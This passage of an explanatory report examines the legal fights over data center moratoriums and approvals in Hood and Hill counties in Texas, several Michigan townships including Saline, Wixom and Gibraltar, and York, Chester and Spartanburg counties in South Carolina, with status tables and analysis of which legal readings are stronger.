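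Eagle and Commissioner Nannette Samuelson brought the moratorium back on February 24. Representative David Cook, who was running for the Senate seat that includes Hood County, argued for it. He recommended a four-month moratorium, during which the county would withdraw its conditional approvals, write standards and appoint a committee to carry them out, Texas Scorecard reported. Cook told the commissioners that courts would presume their action valid and that the county had passed a four-month moratorium before. The earlier moratorium helps his argument because it was never overturned, but it may have stood only because nobody sued.

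Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm all disagreed with him and thought that the county could not impose a moratorium. Commissioner Kevin Andrews read out the firm's advice, which began "The short answer: no," according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium*. The moratorium failed 3–2 again, with Andrews, Jack Wilson and County Judge Ron Massingill opposed. The commissioners then unanimously asked Governor Greg Abbott to call a special session of the Legislature.

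### New rules and three disputes

On March 10 the commissioners unanimously tightened their development rules instead. Developers must now show that enough water is committed to the project and submit a complete plan for any power plant or backup power. Buildings, parking lots and other structures may cover only 10% of a site, down from 50%. Mills told the commissioners that the rules were not "bulletproof" but were stronger than a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Concept Plan*.

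He was probably right, because these rules are development regulations, which are the subject of Subchapter K. The coverage limit is also clearly linked to the watershed, since rain runs off roofs and pavement, but 10% is severe. Comanche Circle's design has 45 buildings of 300,000 square feet each, according to Fort Worth Weekly. If they are single-story, they would cover about 310 acres, or 15% of the site, not counting roads. Matt Long, who helped draft the rules, told Martinez that the aim was to make the rules strict enough "so none of them come." A developer's lawyer would certainly quote him to argue that the county was using a water law to keep out an industry.

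The commissioners applied their stricter approach the same day to Fort Spunky, an 862-acre project whose concept plan they had already approved. A local water utility had since refused to serve the project, and they voted 3–2 to revoke the approval. Kevin Pratt, an executive at the developer, Pacifico Energy, complained that political pressure kept "moving those goal posts" and said that wells on the site would supply enough water. The general manager of the groundwater district told the commissioners that his board would decide whether Pacifico could drill those wells.

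About three weeks later Pacifico sued, calling the decision "unlawful and premature" and seeking at least $250,000. A county with a watershed law has good reason to care about a reliable water source, and the utility named in Pacifico's plan had declined to supply the water. But the county had already approved the plan, and the groundwater board had not yet ruled on the wells. If Pacifico could still find water, the commissioners might have made the approval conditional on that rather than revoking it.

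The companies behind two other projects, Red and Yellow, sued after the commissioners twice delayed a vote. They relied on a state law that automatically approves certain plans if local officials don't act on them within 30 days. The county argued that a concept plan is not one of the "development plans" to which the deadline applies. On July 14 District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the case with prejudice, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026), so the companies can't bring it again in the same form.

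Laura Crawford, who co-founded the local opposition group Protect the Paluxy Valley, called the ruling "a big win." It lets commissioners ask for more information without losing control of a project on the 31st day, but it decided very little about the county's powers. Texas Policy Research, which opposes new county powers, notes that the judge dealt mainly with procedure and the meaning of the deadline law. The companies have appealed to the Second Court of Appeals, which had not ruled at last report.

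The appeal could succeed. The law's list of development plans includes a "general plan" and a "land development application," and a concept plan closely resembles both. The county's own lawyer, Blakely Fernandez, also seemed to accept the deadline before the dispute began. Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Officials Place Conditions on Data Center Plans* reports that Fernandez told the commissioners in January that state law gave them 30 days to act on a concept plan. Such cautious advice doesn't bind a court, but it shows that a careful reader could agree with the companies.

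### Comanche Circle and Somervell County

Hood County gave way on Comanche Circle, its most disputed project. In January the commissioners approved the project's concept plan on the condition that the developer, Sailfish, supply missing details. In April Sailfish's founder, Ryan Hughes, wrote that the county had no power to require a concept plan. On June 1 he wrote again, saying that Sailfish had met every requirement and threatening to sue unless the county dropped its conditions.

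On June 9, five days after Hill County's repeal, the commissioners approved the plan 3–1 without conditions. Samuelson voted no and Eagle was absent. Andrews and Mills both mentioned Hill County as a warning, according to KWBU's *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting* (2026). Outside lawyers advised that most of the engineering details residents wanted belonged in the site development plan, which Sailfish must submit before it can build. Hughes stayed away, citing his safety, but posted comments on the livestream, including one asking where he could get his reputation back.

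If the lawyers were right about the two stages, the county lost less than the audience feared, because it can still examine drainage, water, wastewater and environmental effects. But it gave up its conditions under threat of a lawsuit, and other developers have probably noticed. The March limit on coverage could cause a new dispute, since Sailfish may claim a vested right to the looser rule in force when it filed its plan in 2025.

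The project has a bigger problem than the county, because NRG, which was going to supply its electricity, withdrew its application for a permit to build a gas power plant. The concept plan is valid for two years, so Hughes has time to find another supplier. Fort Spunky's trouble also began with a supplier, in that case a water utility. In Texas, a data center's suppliers and the state agencies that issue its permits may be better able to stop it than county commissioners are.

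Comanche Circle would straddle the line between Hood County and Somervell County, which has no watershed law like Hood County's. In June Marfa Public Radio reported that Somervell's commissioners had approved a resolution opposing new data centers until the state offers more guidance. The resolution gave developers little to sue over. Paterson doubted that any other county would try a moratorium after Hill County's experience. "You basically just get clubbed with a ridiculous amount of money," he said.

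### What the state has offered

Hood County asked Paxton on February 23 whether Subchapter K allows a moratorium and, if so, for how long (RQ-0633-KP in the Texas Association of Counties' *AG Opinions and Requests*). Mills warned in June that the answer might not come until after the November election, in which Paxton was running for the US Senate. The county was still waiting on August 11, when *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (Love, 2026) reported on the industry's donations to him. This doesn't show that Paxton delayed the opinion because of the donations. He also had an ordinary political reason to avoid the subject, since any answer would anger either the industry or the residents of a heavily Republican county.

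Governor Greg Abbott moved slightly toward regulation in June. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, described his legislative proposals as a striking call for regulation from a Republican governor in a state that prides itself on welcoming business. His directive to state utility regulators covered electric bills but not whether a county may refuse a site. By August, efforts to regulate the industry had made little progress because state leaders were divided, according to Hunt and McAfee (2026), in *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans*.

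The main proposal so far for the session that begins in January 2027 is Senate Bill 338. Senator Charles Perry, a Lubbock Republican who chairs the committee on water and rural affairs, filed it in November after a seven-hour hearing in September. The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026) lists 15 joint authors, who with Perry make up 16 of the Senate's 31 members, a bare majority. One joint author is Cook, who won his race and will represent Hood County in the Senate.

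The bill would require new data centers to use closed-loop cooling, something at least as efficient, or water that is undrinkable without treatment, such as seawater. Regulators told the hearing that evaporative cooling uses about 3.8 times as much water as closed loops. Developers would have to disclose how much water they expect to need, and operators would have to report their actual use every year. The Public Utility Commission could set statewide standards for noise, light and distance from neighbors. A data center that broke these rules could lose its grid connection, certain state approvals or its local tax breaks. The bill would also prevent any tax break from covering more than half of a data center's market value.

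This would give people in unincorporated areas protections that their counties can't now provide, and the threat to a grid connection is stronger than any fine a county could impose. But the state would write and enforce the standards, and the bill's announced provisions would not let counties pause or refuse a project. Perry's approach is therefore closer to the position of Bettencourt, who dislikes a "crazy patchwork quilt" of local rules, than to what Hood County's residents asked for, though it would address many of their complaints. The Texas Republican Party has also made regulating large data centers a priority for the session.

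The table gives the status of each local dispute.

| Dispute | June 2026 | December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill County's moratorium | Repealed June 4 | Repealed | Goldenstein |
| Hill County's checklist | Adopted June 4 | No later change confirmed | Goldenstein |
| RCM Hill's suit | Pending in early June | Dropped | KXXV |
| Hood County's proposed moratorium | Rejected twice in February | No moratorium confirmed | Texas Scorecard |
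| Fort Spunky | Concept plan revoked in March; suit pending | Outcome of suit unconfirmed | Martinez |
| Projects Red and Yellow | Suit pending | Dismissed July 14; no ruling on appeal confirmed | KTTZ; Texas Policy Research |
| Comanche Circle | Concept plan approved June 9 | Site plan approval unconfirmed | KWBU |
| Somervell County's resolution | Adopted | No later change confirmed | Marfa Public Radio |
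| Hood County's request to the attorney general | Awaiting an opinion | No opinion confirmed | Love |

### Which reading of the law is stronger

The developers are very probably right about ordinary Texas counties. Nobody has found a statute that lets a county pause development in general, and Colmenero's reading of the road and health laws is convincing. Making the pause short or promising to study the problem doesn't give a county that power. Hill County would most likely have lost on the question of its authority, though RCM Hill might then have recovered far less than $100 million.

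Hood County has a much better case, though probably still not a winning one. Its supporters can argue that the power to regulate development implies the power to stop accepting plans for a few months while the county rewrites its rules. Otherwise, developers could file under the old rules as soon as they heard that new ones were coming. But courts ask whether an implied power is necessary, and Hood County weakened that argument in March when it adopted strict new rules without a pause. The Legislature has also written a specific statute for city moratoriums but included no such provision in the general law for counties. Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?* argues that a county needs clear legislative authorization to impose a moratorium. Subchapter K clearly authorizes regulations, but it does not clearly authorize a pause.

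Another weakness of the draft order was that it covered every kind of industrial development. A law for protecting a watershed is a better basis for a four-month pause on projects that would use a lot of groundwater than for a six-month pause on all industry. It is also a good basis for refusing a project if the developer can't show where its water will come from. Hughes's claim that the county can't even require a concept plan is the weakest of the developers' arguments, because it would leave Subchapter K with little effect.

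The pending cases may not resolve whether a Texas county may stop a data center. The Second Court of Appeals can decide the case about Projects Red and Yellow by interpreting the 30-day deadline, without ruling on moratoriums. Pacifico's suit could show how far the county may go in judging a project's water supply, unless the two sides settle. An opinion from the attorney general would influence commissioners and their insurers, but a judge could disagree with it. The Legislature could resolve the question by passing a law that grants or denies counties the power to pause development.

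Hood County may also provide the test case that Paterson said Texas lacks. Mark Lowery, who calls himself "a solid no" on data centers, ran unopposed to replace Massingill as county judge and takes office in January. Massingill voted against both moratoriums. If Lowery votes for one and the other four members vote as they did in February, it would pass 3–2, and a developer would almost certainly sue.

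## Lawsuits against Michigan towns that refused or paused projects

Unlike most Texas counties, Michigan's cities and townships can zone their land, but developers sue them too. State law limits exclusionary zoning, so a township cannot use its zoning power to keep data centers out altogether. In 2025 Saline Township, a farming community in Washtenaw County, refused to rezone land for a data center. The developer sued two days later, the township settled within five weeks, and construction is under way. In August 2026 developers also sued the cities of Wixom and Gibraltar over their pauses, and no ruling in either case is confirmed.

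### Michigan's pauses in June

Most of the 52 or more Michigan communities with a pause at the end of June had probably adopted it before June, since Bommarito's dataset already listed 34 in April. Saline Township's board approved a one-year industrial pause on June 10, and Texas Township's board approved a 12-month pause later that month. The vote counts are unconfirmed, as are any extensions in June. Solon Township in Kent County extended its pause on July 13, to February 9, 2027, according to Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026).

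Allendale Township's board planned to vote on June 8 on a one-year pause that would also cover battery storage and large solar and wind farms, according to WKAR's *Meridian Township is officially putting a pause on any data centers* (2026). The outcome is unconfirmed. Silver Creek Township's *Resolution No. 2026-003 Data Center Moratorium* (2026) lists data centers, short-term rentals, and solar energy as new land uses that the township's code handles badly, so planners there were probably more worried about an old code than about a particular developer.

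*Data center site plan denied in Allen Park* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the planning commission of Allen Park, a Detroit suburb, refused a 26-megawatt data center on June 4. The vote was 7–2. The commissioners' reasons included missing information and the extensive revisions the plan needed to comply with the zoning ordinance (Planet Detroit, 2026). A refusal on these grounds is fairly safe legally, because the developer, Solstice Data, can correct the plan and try again. The city council was also considering a six-month pause, but its decision is unconfirmed.

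On June 23, lawmakers, residents and local officials gathered on the Capitol steps to demand more local control (Davidson, 2026, *Michigan lawmakers, local officials and residents renew push*). State senators had proposed a one-year statewide pause, but Governor Gretchen Whitmer opposes blocking data centers, according to News From The States.

### The rule against exclusionary zoning

Michigan townships usually can't simply refuse data centers, though Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that officials new to the subject usually begin by asking whether they can. Under the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, a local government may not totally exclude a land use if there is a demonstrated need for it. Baldori Law notes exceptions for uses that are unlawful and for communities that have no appropriate location.

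David Landry, a lawyer for Saline Township, told residents that the need can come from the township or the surrounding area, which in their case could mean all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. This makes the rule hard on small townships, because a developer can point to demand across the county even when a community of 2,000 people hardly needs a hyperscale data center. The township's best reply may be that it has no suitable site. Michael Homier, who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that some places lack the land or resources, and that an industrial or previously developed site may suit a data center better than farmland.

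A township can allow data centers in one district, set conditions there and refuse them everywhere else, because the rule does not give a developer the right to build on any particular site. In May, for example, Oakland Charter Township limited data centers to its research and development district and required special review. But a township takes a legal risk if it sets conditions that no site could meet, because a developer would argue that they amount to a ban.

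A pause is temporary, and officials are supposed to use it to decide where data centers can go, so it may not break the rule even though it keeps out every new data center while it lasts. Michigan townships used pauses in the same way when wind turbines arrived in the early 2000s, according to Mullhaupt. Brian Connolly, who studies real estate at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that pauses adopted after a new land use emerges tend to hold up in court, but that municipalities can get into trouble by extending them indefinitely.

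Some extensions are getting long. On December 3, Oshtemo Township's planning commission recommended extending the township's data center pause until the end of 2027, according to Public Media Network's *Oshtemo Township Planning Commission Recommends Extending Energy and Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The township board has not adopted the extension. One more year is far from indefinite, but if the extension were challenged in court, the board would need to show what work still required it.

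Saline Township had no industrial land, so every data center there needed a rezoning. Refusing one project could therefore look like a policy of never allowing any, which would go further than a temporary pause.

### The Saline Township settlement

In June 2026, Marfa Public Radio mentioned a Michigan town that had voted to limit data centers, faced pressure from a developer and settled. The town is almost certainly Saline Township, although its board had only refused a single rezoning, not limited data centers in general.

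The developer, Related Digital, wanted to build on about 250 acres of a 575-acre farmland site. The $7 billion project, now called The Barn, is for Oracle and OpenAI. On September 10, 2025, the board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land. Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department and emergency services were not ready for it.

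Landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued the township in county court on September 12. They said the refusal was exclusionary zoning, which they argued the state constitution forbids, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A company spokesperson called the decision an "arbitrary refusal." The township's reasons for refusing this project did not address the claim that the township had no place for any data center.

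The plaintiffs had not yet asked for damages, but township attorney Fred Lucas warned residents that they might. He mentioned a northern Michigan township that had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, and called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible," Planet Detroit (2025) reported. For Saline Township's 2,277 residents, a judgment of that size would be almost $22,000 each. Even a small chance of it would worry a board that also had to pay its own lawyers.

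The board met with its planners and attorneys on October 1 and approved a settlement proposal after more than two hours in private, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The vote was 4–1, with only Supervisor Jim Marion opposed. Sheldon reported in *Saline Township Settles Lawsuit As Data Center Project Moves Forward* that Judge Julia Owdziej signed the resulting consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order.

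Planet Detroit (2025) describes the main terms:

- Related Digital pays $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for area fire services.
- About 200 acres of the site stay as farmland, wetlands and open space, and the company commits not to expand the data center.
- The data center has its own well and waste treatment, and does not use water for cooling.
- Noise may not exceed 55 decibels.
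- The company sets up a fund for dismantling the data center one day.

The noise limit is 10 decibels lower than the one DC BLOX later offered in Nashville, so most people would hear noise at that limit as about half as loud. The $14 million in payments is less impressive because it is 0.2% of the project's cost and the fire services money is for the wider area. The developer separately estimated that the township would receive at least $1.6 million a year in taxes through 2039, or about $700 per resident.

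Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have received none of these protections if it had lost in court. Tim Bruneau, a resident, thought the township's lawyers had scared the board. He wanted the board to ask for far more or keep fighting, and he worried that cooling without evaporation would take more electricity. Settling was defensible because the lack of industrial land gave the developer a serious claim. But Related Digital wanted to start work on the $7 billion project that fall, and it might well have paid more to avoid months in court.

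### After the settlement

On January 14, 2026, the township board rezoned the site as industrial because it believed a court order required this. Later that month, it voted 5–0 to make the land agricultural again. Landry explained that a court cannot tell a township how to zone, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026). The reversal did not affect the data center, which the consent judgment allows, but it meant residents no longer had a rezoning to overturn by referendum.

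It may also have weakened the protection that Lucas had expected the settlement's industrial site to give the township against further claims of exclusionary zoning. The township can still answer such claims by pointing to its data center, but that answer is weaker against a developer who wants to build some other kind of industry. At the January meeting, Landry discussed a moratorium on future industrial uses, and the board asked its planners to study those uses, according to The Sun Times News. The June pause therefore gives the township time to fix a gap that its first lawsuit exposed.

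Residents also tried to undo the settlement in court. Kathryn Haushalter, who lives near the site, argued that the township broke the Open Meetings Act by not voting on the settlement in public. Planet Detroit reported that her lawyer, Robby Dube, also argued that the consent judgment allowed a form of conditional zoning that the township's own ordinance forbids. In February a county judge refused to let her join the case. Haushalter and other residents had filed a separate suit against the township on January 28, and its outcome is unconfirmed. These disputes concerned how the township settled, not whether it could have refused the project.

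OpenAI and its partners held a ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1. By June 10 the developer had most of its county and state permits, although state regulators were still reviewing the drinking water and wastewater plants, according to The Sun Times News. The township was following up reports of trucks on the wrong roads and a lighting problem. It also planned to have its own acoustics engineer check the developer's noise figures, at the developer's expense. The settlement gave local officials specific limits to enforce but did not stop the data center. Baldori Law still listed the site as under construction in September.

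### Wixom and Gibraltar

Wixom, in Oakland County, began work on data center rules in November 2025, when the council asked its planners to review the code, and adopted a six-month pause on March 24, 2026, according to the city's *Data Center Moratorium & Ordinance*. On June 29 the planners held a hearing and sent draft rules to the council. The draft would allow data centers in three industrial and research districts after a public hearing, and would require noise studies and minimum distances from homes.

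A local developer, Wixom Industrial One, had assembled 54 acres and wanted to build three data center buildings there. *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium* (Rajkovic, 2026) reported that the council refused in July to exempt the developer from the pause, and that the developer sued in federal court on August 7. The company says its land was already zoned for a data center. It also accuses the city of using the company's rough site plan to write rules that would exclude any data center.

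The city's early start is good evidence that the pause was for writing rules. The rules could still be too strict, which a judge could check by mapping the required distances around homes and seeing how much usable land is left. The council began considering the rules in August, with a month left in the pause, and Planet Detroit reported that finishing them early might resolve the suit.

Gibraltar's city council voted on March 9 for a one-year pause, when the developer Raeden had already applied to build a 100-megawatt data center on the former McLouth Steel property. The zoning there permits data centers, according to a city fact sheet. Raeden and the property's owner sued on August 17, arguing that the city should have reviewed the application under its existing rules. In March, Raeden's co-founder, Jason Green, had told Planet Detroit that without community support "there's no reason for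 us to be here." After the suit, he said the company only wanted the review to resume, according to WXYZ's *Data center developer sues Gibraltar, claiming moratorium unlawfully halted project* (2026).

Raeden has a fair complaint about timing, but Michigan courts have traditionally protected developers from new rules only after they have obtained a permit and done substantial construction. Raeden had done neither, and its contract to buy the property depends on approval, which limits what it could lose. Connolly suspects that the company sued to get the city to negotiate. He also pointed out that towns naturally adopt a pause only when a project seems likely, so the fact that one developer prompted this one proves little.

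A court can still block a pause aimed at one person. According to *Barn ban* in Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's publication, the Alaiedon Township board adopted a nine-month halt on farm buildings within a week of an appeals panel's vote in favor of a farmer's barn. Internal emails tied the measure to his case. Judge Morgan Cole blocked it while the suit continued and found that the farmer would probably win. The ruling, apparently from 2025, is only a limited warning to Gibraltar because Michigan's Right to Farm Act gives barns special protection and the township had already granted another resident's request for a barn in front of a home.

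### Whether the threat of a lawsuit decides the dispute

Michigan towns have continued to adopt moratoriums despite developers' lawsuits against Wixom and Gibraltar. Garfield Township adopted a one-year pause on August 25, after both suits were filed. Alpena Township's board did the same in November by a unanimous vote of the members present, according to The Alpena News' *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). In Texas, by contrast, Robert Paterson expected Hill County's repeal to scare other counties away from moratoriums.

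Threats of a lawsuit have had mixed results in Lyon Township, where planners conditionally approved a 1.8-million-square-foot data center called Project Flex in September 2025. The township's six-month pause, adopted in March, covered only new applications. WXYZ's *Lyon Township residents push back on data center as developer threatens lawsuit* reported that the developer, Verrus, argued in a letter that the industrial zoning allowed the project by right and that the township could check only technical compliance. Its lawyers demanded a decision on June 8. *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September* (Rajkovic, 2026) reported that Verrus was still waiting for final approval nearly three months later, with another hearing set for September 14.

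The risk of a lawsuit discouraged officials from trying to cancel the project. Trustee Robert Swain said that trying to overturn the planners' decision would probably bring a multimillion-dollar lawsuit without stopping the project, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Residents fight back* (2026). By contrast, 404 Media's *Township fights nuclear weapons data center by passing a moratorium* reports that Ypsilanti Township officials kept fighting a University of Michigan data center after the university threatened legal action over a 365-day halt on supplying water to data centers.

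A threat to sue seems to work best on a small government with a weak legal position, as in Saline Township. It is less persuasive when the town already has industrial land and is writing rules. The table gives the status of each dispute.

| Place | Dispute | June 2026 | December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township | Refused rezoning, settled in October 2025 | Under construction | Under construction at last report, in September | Baldori Law |
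| Wixom | Six-month pause | In force; no suit yet | Pause ended in September unless extended; outcome of suit unconfirmed | City of Wixom; Rajkovic |
| Gibraltar | One-year pause | In force; no suit yet | In force by its terms, to March 2027; outcome of suit unconfirmed | Planet Detroit |
| Lyon Township | Final approval of Project Flex | Undecided | Outcome of September hearing unconfirmed | Rajkovic |
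| Allen Park | Refused site plan | Refused June 4 | Any appeal unconfirmed | Planet Detroit |
| Ypsilanti Township | One-year halt on water for data centers | In force | In force by its terms, to April 2027; no suit confirmed | 404 Media |

### What makes a pause hold up

Towns are now writing moratoriums with lawsuits in mind. The city of Ypsilanti, which is separate from the township, passed both a 60-day emergency ordinance and a 365-day resolution in March. According to WEMU's *City of Ypsilanti passes data center moratorium* (2026), the ordinance would be the better defense against a developer's lawsuit because it is binding law. Wixom used only a resolution, so its developer could argue that the council had no power to suspend an ordinance that way. Fruitland Township's *Article XXVIII Data Center Moratorium Ordinance* (2026) puts the pause into the zoning code and begins with findings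 about possible harm to residents and property.

Garfield Township created a formal procedure for moratoriums before it imposed one. Its supervisor, Joe McManus, said that towns with "knee-jerk moratoriums" were losing in court (Milligan, 2026, *Garfield Township Issues Moratorium on Data Centers*). He did not name a case, and there is no known Michigan ruling against a data center pause. The procedure may soon be useful anyway, because Garfield's pause stopped a small data center whose developer had already submitted an incomplete application.

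No Michigan court is known to have upheld a data center pause against a developer either. The belief that a carefully drafted pause will survive a lawsuit is based mostly on lawyers' opinions and older land-use cases. The dismissal of DC BLOX's suit in Nashville adds little support, because the court relied partly on a flaw in the company's complaint that another developer could avoid.

Many pauses may expire before a judge can rule on them. Wixom's had only about seven weeks left when the developer sued. After a pause expires, a court can still consider damages for the delay, but it can no longer strike down the moratorium. A town can therefore use a pause to finish its rules without a court ever deciding whether the pause was legal. The developer's next lawsuit will probably challenge those rules.

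## Whether a pause reaches projects already under construction in South Carolina

In South Carolina, as in Orangetown, New York, a pause may exempt the data center that made people ask for it. The county councils of York, Chester and Spartanburg each took a step toward a pause on Monday, June 15, but none of the three pauses was fully adopted by the end of the month. York County already had a large campus under construction, with several buildings still to come. State law protects a building once the county has approved its plans, so York's pause can probably delay only the later buildings that don't yet have approved plans.

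### York County's nine-month pause

York County, just south of Charlotte, North Carolina, had been tightening its data center rules since February. Until then, developers could build data centers in its industrial districts by right. In its first vote, on February 6, the council unanimously backed an ordinance that would require developers to get a special exception from the Board of Zoning Appeals, according to WRHI's *York County Council Advances New Data Center Regulations in Special Meeting* (2026). The ordinance advanced 5–2 in a second vote on March 16, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances Stricter Data Center Regulations* (2026).

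On May 26 the council's planning and zoning committee decided that the new rules needed more work, including research on electricity rates, noise, generator limits, and whether data centers should produce their own power. Laura Dover, the interim county attorney, advised hiring an expert if the committee wanted more precise standards. The members then recommended, without opposition, a nine-month moratorium, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *York County Planning & Zoning Committee Recommends 9-Month Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

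South Carolina counties vote on an ordinance three times. York County's council passed the first reading on June 15, but Councilman William "Bump" Roddey abstained because he did not know whether the moratorium would apply to the campus under construction. Nobody seconded his motion to get legal advice in a closed session, according to WRHI's *York County Council Approves Data Center Moratorium First Reading* (2026). The second reading passed 7–0 on June 29, according to WRHI's *York County Council Passes Second Reading of $1.5 Billion Biopharma Deal* (2026). The planning commission, which advises the council, did not take up the moratorium until the next day, when it recommended it unanimously, according to Govly's *York County Planning & Commission Meeting* (2026).

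The council gave the moratorium final approval on July 13 in a 6–0 vote, with Roddey absent, and it took effect immediately. *York County Council approves nine month data center moratorium* (Hyslip, 2026) reports that the county may not accept site plans for new data centers in unincorporated areas or issue special exceptions, conditional use permits or any other development approval for them. Staff must also put pending applications on hold. The pause runs into April 2027, and the council can extend it by resolution.

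York County will likely extend its pause. On October 5, almost three months in, the county had not yet asked for bids on the study planned for that time. WSOC-TV's *York County hoping to put out bids for data center study* (2026) reports that experts may be hard to find. That excuse is believable, since hundreds of local governments want the same advice, but the county had known since May that it would need outside help.

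### What the vested rights law protects

South Carolina's Vested Rights Act took effect in July 2005. It gives a landowner a two-year right to build once the local government approves a "site specific development plan," according to Justia's *2018 South Carolina Code of Laws* (2018). Such a plan describes with reasonable certainty what the owner will build on a particular property and how densely. In Dorchester County, for example, it can be a preliminary subdivision plan, a variance or a conditional use permit plan.

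The South Carolina General Assembly defined approval as a final action that authorizes the plan. A developer whose complete application is still pending when a moratorium begins therefore has no vested right under this part of the law.

The right can last much longer than two years. If a local government has not adopted its own vesting rules, the Act requires it to grant at least five annual extensions if the owner asks, unless it has amended its development rules to forbid them, according to LegalFix. A plan approved in June 2026 could thus stay protected until June 2033. Later zoning changes do not affect the uses and density in the plan. A county also can't make a developer waive vested rights in exchange for an approval (Justia's *2013 South Carolina Code of Laws* (2013)).

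### The pending ordinance doctrine and the rush to file

These rules give developers a strong reason to file early. York's moratorium took 48 days to go from the committee's recommendation to the final vote, and anyone could follow its progress. If the old rules had applied until the last day, a developer who won approval in that time could have stayed under them for years. A developer may not need to buy the land first, because the South Carolina General Assembly (2004) allowed someone who holds an option on a property to submit plans on the owner's behalf.

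The pending ordinance doctrine lets a county apply an ordinance to new applications while the council is still considering it. Joanie Winters, the attorney for Newberry County, told the county council in June that after a first reading "it is like the Ordinance has already passed," according to minutes in the Newberry County Council's *County Council Agenda* (2026). The council can still amend or reject the ordinance, but a developer who files after the first reading can't count on the old rules.

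York invoked the doctrine for its February ordinance, so the requirement for a special exception applied immediately to new applications, according to the Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances New Data Center Regulations in Special Meeting* (2026). The ordinance was still waiting for its final vote in late May, so York had been able to apply draft rules for more than three months. This is hard on developers, who have to plan around rules that may change, but it probably did a lot to prevent a rush of applications before the moratorium. Whether York invoked the doctrine again for the moratorium itself is unconfirmed.

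The doctrine affects applications, but the Vested Rights Act protects approvals, so a developer who wants to be safe must get a plan approved before the first reading. That usually means filing before the public hears of a moratorium. Some places require only a timely application. Charlotte's pause, for example, at first exempted any project with a complete application by June 8, according to the city's June guidance.

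### The nine buildings of the QTS campus

The campus that worried Roddey, near Lake Wylie, belongs to the data center company QTS. QTS plans nine buildings but had only a few under construction in June. "There's no safeguards at the moment," said Shawn Donahue, who lives nearby. He told WSOC-TV that he was happy with the council's first vote but left the meeting unsure whether it would affect QTS.

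When Roddey asked, Dover called it "a difficult question to answer with specificity." The county later told the station that the moratorium would apply to "all projects except those which have established vested rights." That is legally accurate, but Donahue can't tell from it which buildings have those rights, because that depends on how far each one has progressed.

York County's moratorium stops the county from approving new data centers, so a finished one, which already has the approvals it needs, can keep operating. Anderson County goes further and bars existing data centers from expanding, according to Wilson, in *Council Oks Data Center Moratorium, Tax Incentives for 2 New Industries*. Even that ban would let the existing buildings keep operating.

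A building under construction should also be safe if the county has approved its plan, because QTS has a right to complete what that plan describes. That right may not cover changes to the plan. If QTS wanted to add generators that the plan did not show, the county could argue that they need a new approval and that the moratorium forbids one.

The pause matters most for buildings that have no permit yet. Julie Ferrell, a resident, told the council that five of the nine QTS buildings had not entered the permit process and asked it to apply the moratorium to them. If QTS has no approved plan for one of these buildings, York County can't accept a site plan for it before April 2027. But if the county approved one site plan for the whole campus, as it may have, QTS might need only building permits for the other five and would have a strong argument that they are vested too.

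The Act also recognizes a "phased development plan," which shows what an owner intends to build on a property in stages. QTS told WSOC-TV that it would develop the campus in phases, but that does not prove that the county approved a phased development plan.

The county's original deal with QTS does not settle the question either. The council approved it in September 2023 under the code name Project Cobra, and residents were still asking in June how much tax revenue it would bring. The deal is a tax agreement, not a site plan, so it probably gives no right to build. However, the Act does not affect development agreements and allows courts to find vested rights under other statutes, according to Counsel Stack's *South Carolina Statutes*. A development agreement is a contract that can fix the rules for a project in advance. It is unconfirmed whether QTS has one, or whether the county has made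 any public decision about the five buildings.

Construction of the campus continued after the pause began and was still under way on September 24 (WSOC-TV's *Data center drives Lake Wylie property values up 123%* (2026)). Even if the pause covers all five later buildings, it may affect QTS very little, because the company can spend those nine months on the first four, though a long extension would affect it more.

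### Chester County's vote in June

Chester County, just south of York County, proposed a six-month pause on accepting data center applications. The county council's June 15 vote was only a first reading, according to South Carolina Public Radio's *Chester County Council considers temporary pause on data center applications* (2026) and WSOC-TV's *Chester County leaders seek moratorium on data centers* (2026). The council was still considering the pause on July 2 and approved it unanimously on July 20, according to WSOC-TV's *Chester County approves 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The pause therefore became law in July and should last until about January 20, 2027.

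In February, Spartanburg County's council unanimously rejected a tax deal for a $3 billion data center at its third reading, after approving it at the first two.

Lee's *Chester County approves temporary moratorium for data center projects* reports that, unusually, the county adopted zoning rules for data centers shortly before it approved the pause. The rules cover water, noise and setbacks, so the usual argument that a county needs time because it has no rules for data centers doesn't apply. Council Chair Pete Wilson said the pause would let the county learn from experts and hear from residents, and the county planned workshops on the power grid, utilities, the economy and the environment. WSOC-TV's *County weighs data center moratorium, potential economic benefits* (2026) included the argument that a data center could cut residents' taxes by large percentages.

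Six months is enough for a series of workshops. The pause is also unlikely to raise York's problem, because no data center is known to be under construction in Chester County.

### Spartanburg County and the former Kohler plant

Spartanburg County's leaders first planned to wait for the state. In February, as residents fought TigerDC's $3 billion project, council chairman Manning Lynch promised that the council would not vote on any other new data center until the legislature set statewide rules. TigerDC withdrew, according to Spartan Weekly's *Legislative bills, moratorium filed for regulating data centers* (2026). But two Senate bills on data centers never reached a floor vote, and state Representative Steven Long's proposal for a statewide pause until 2028 is not known to have passed.

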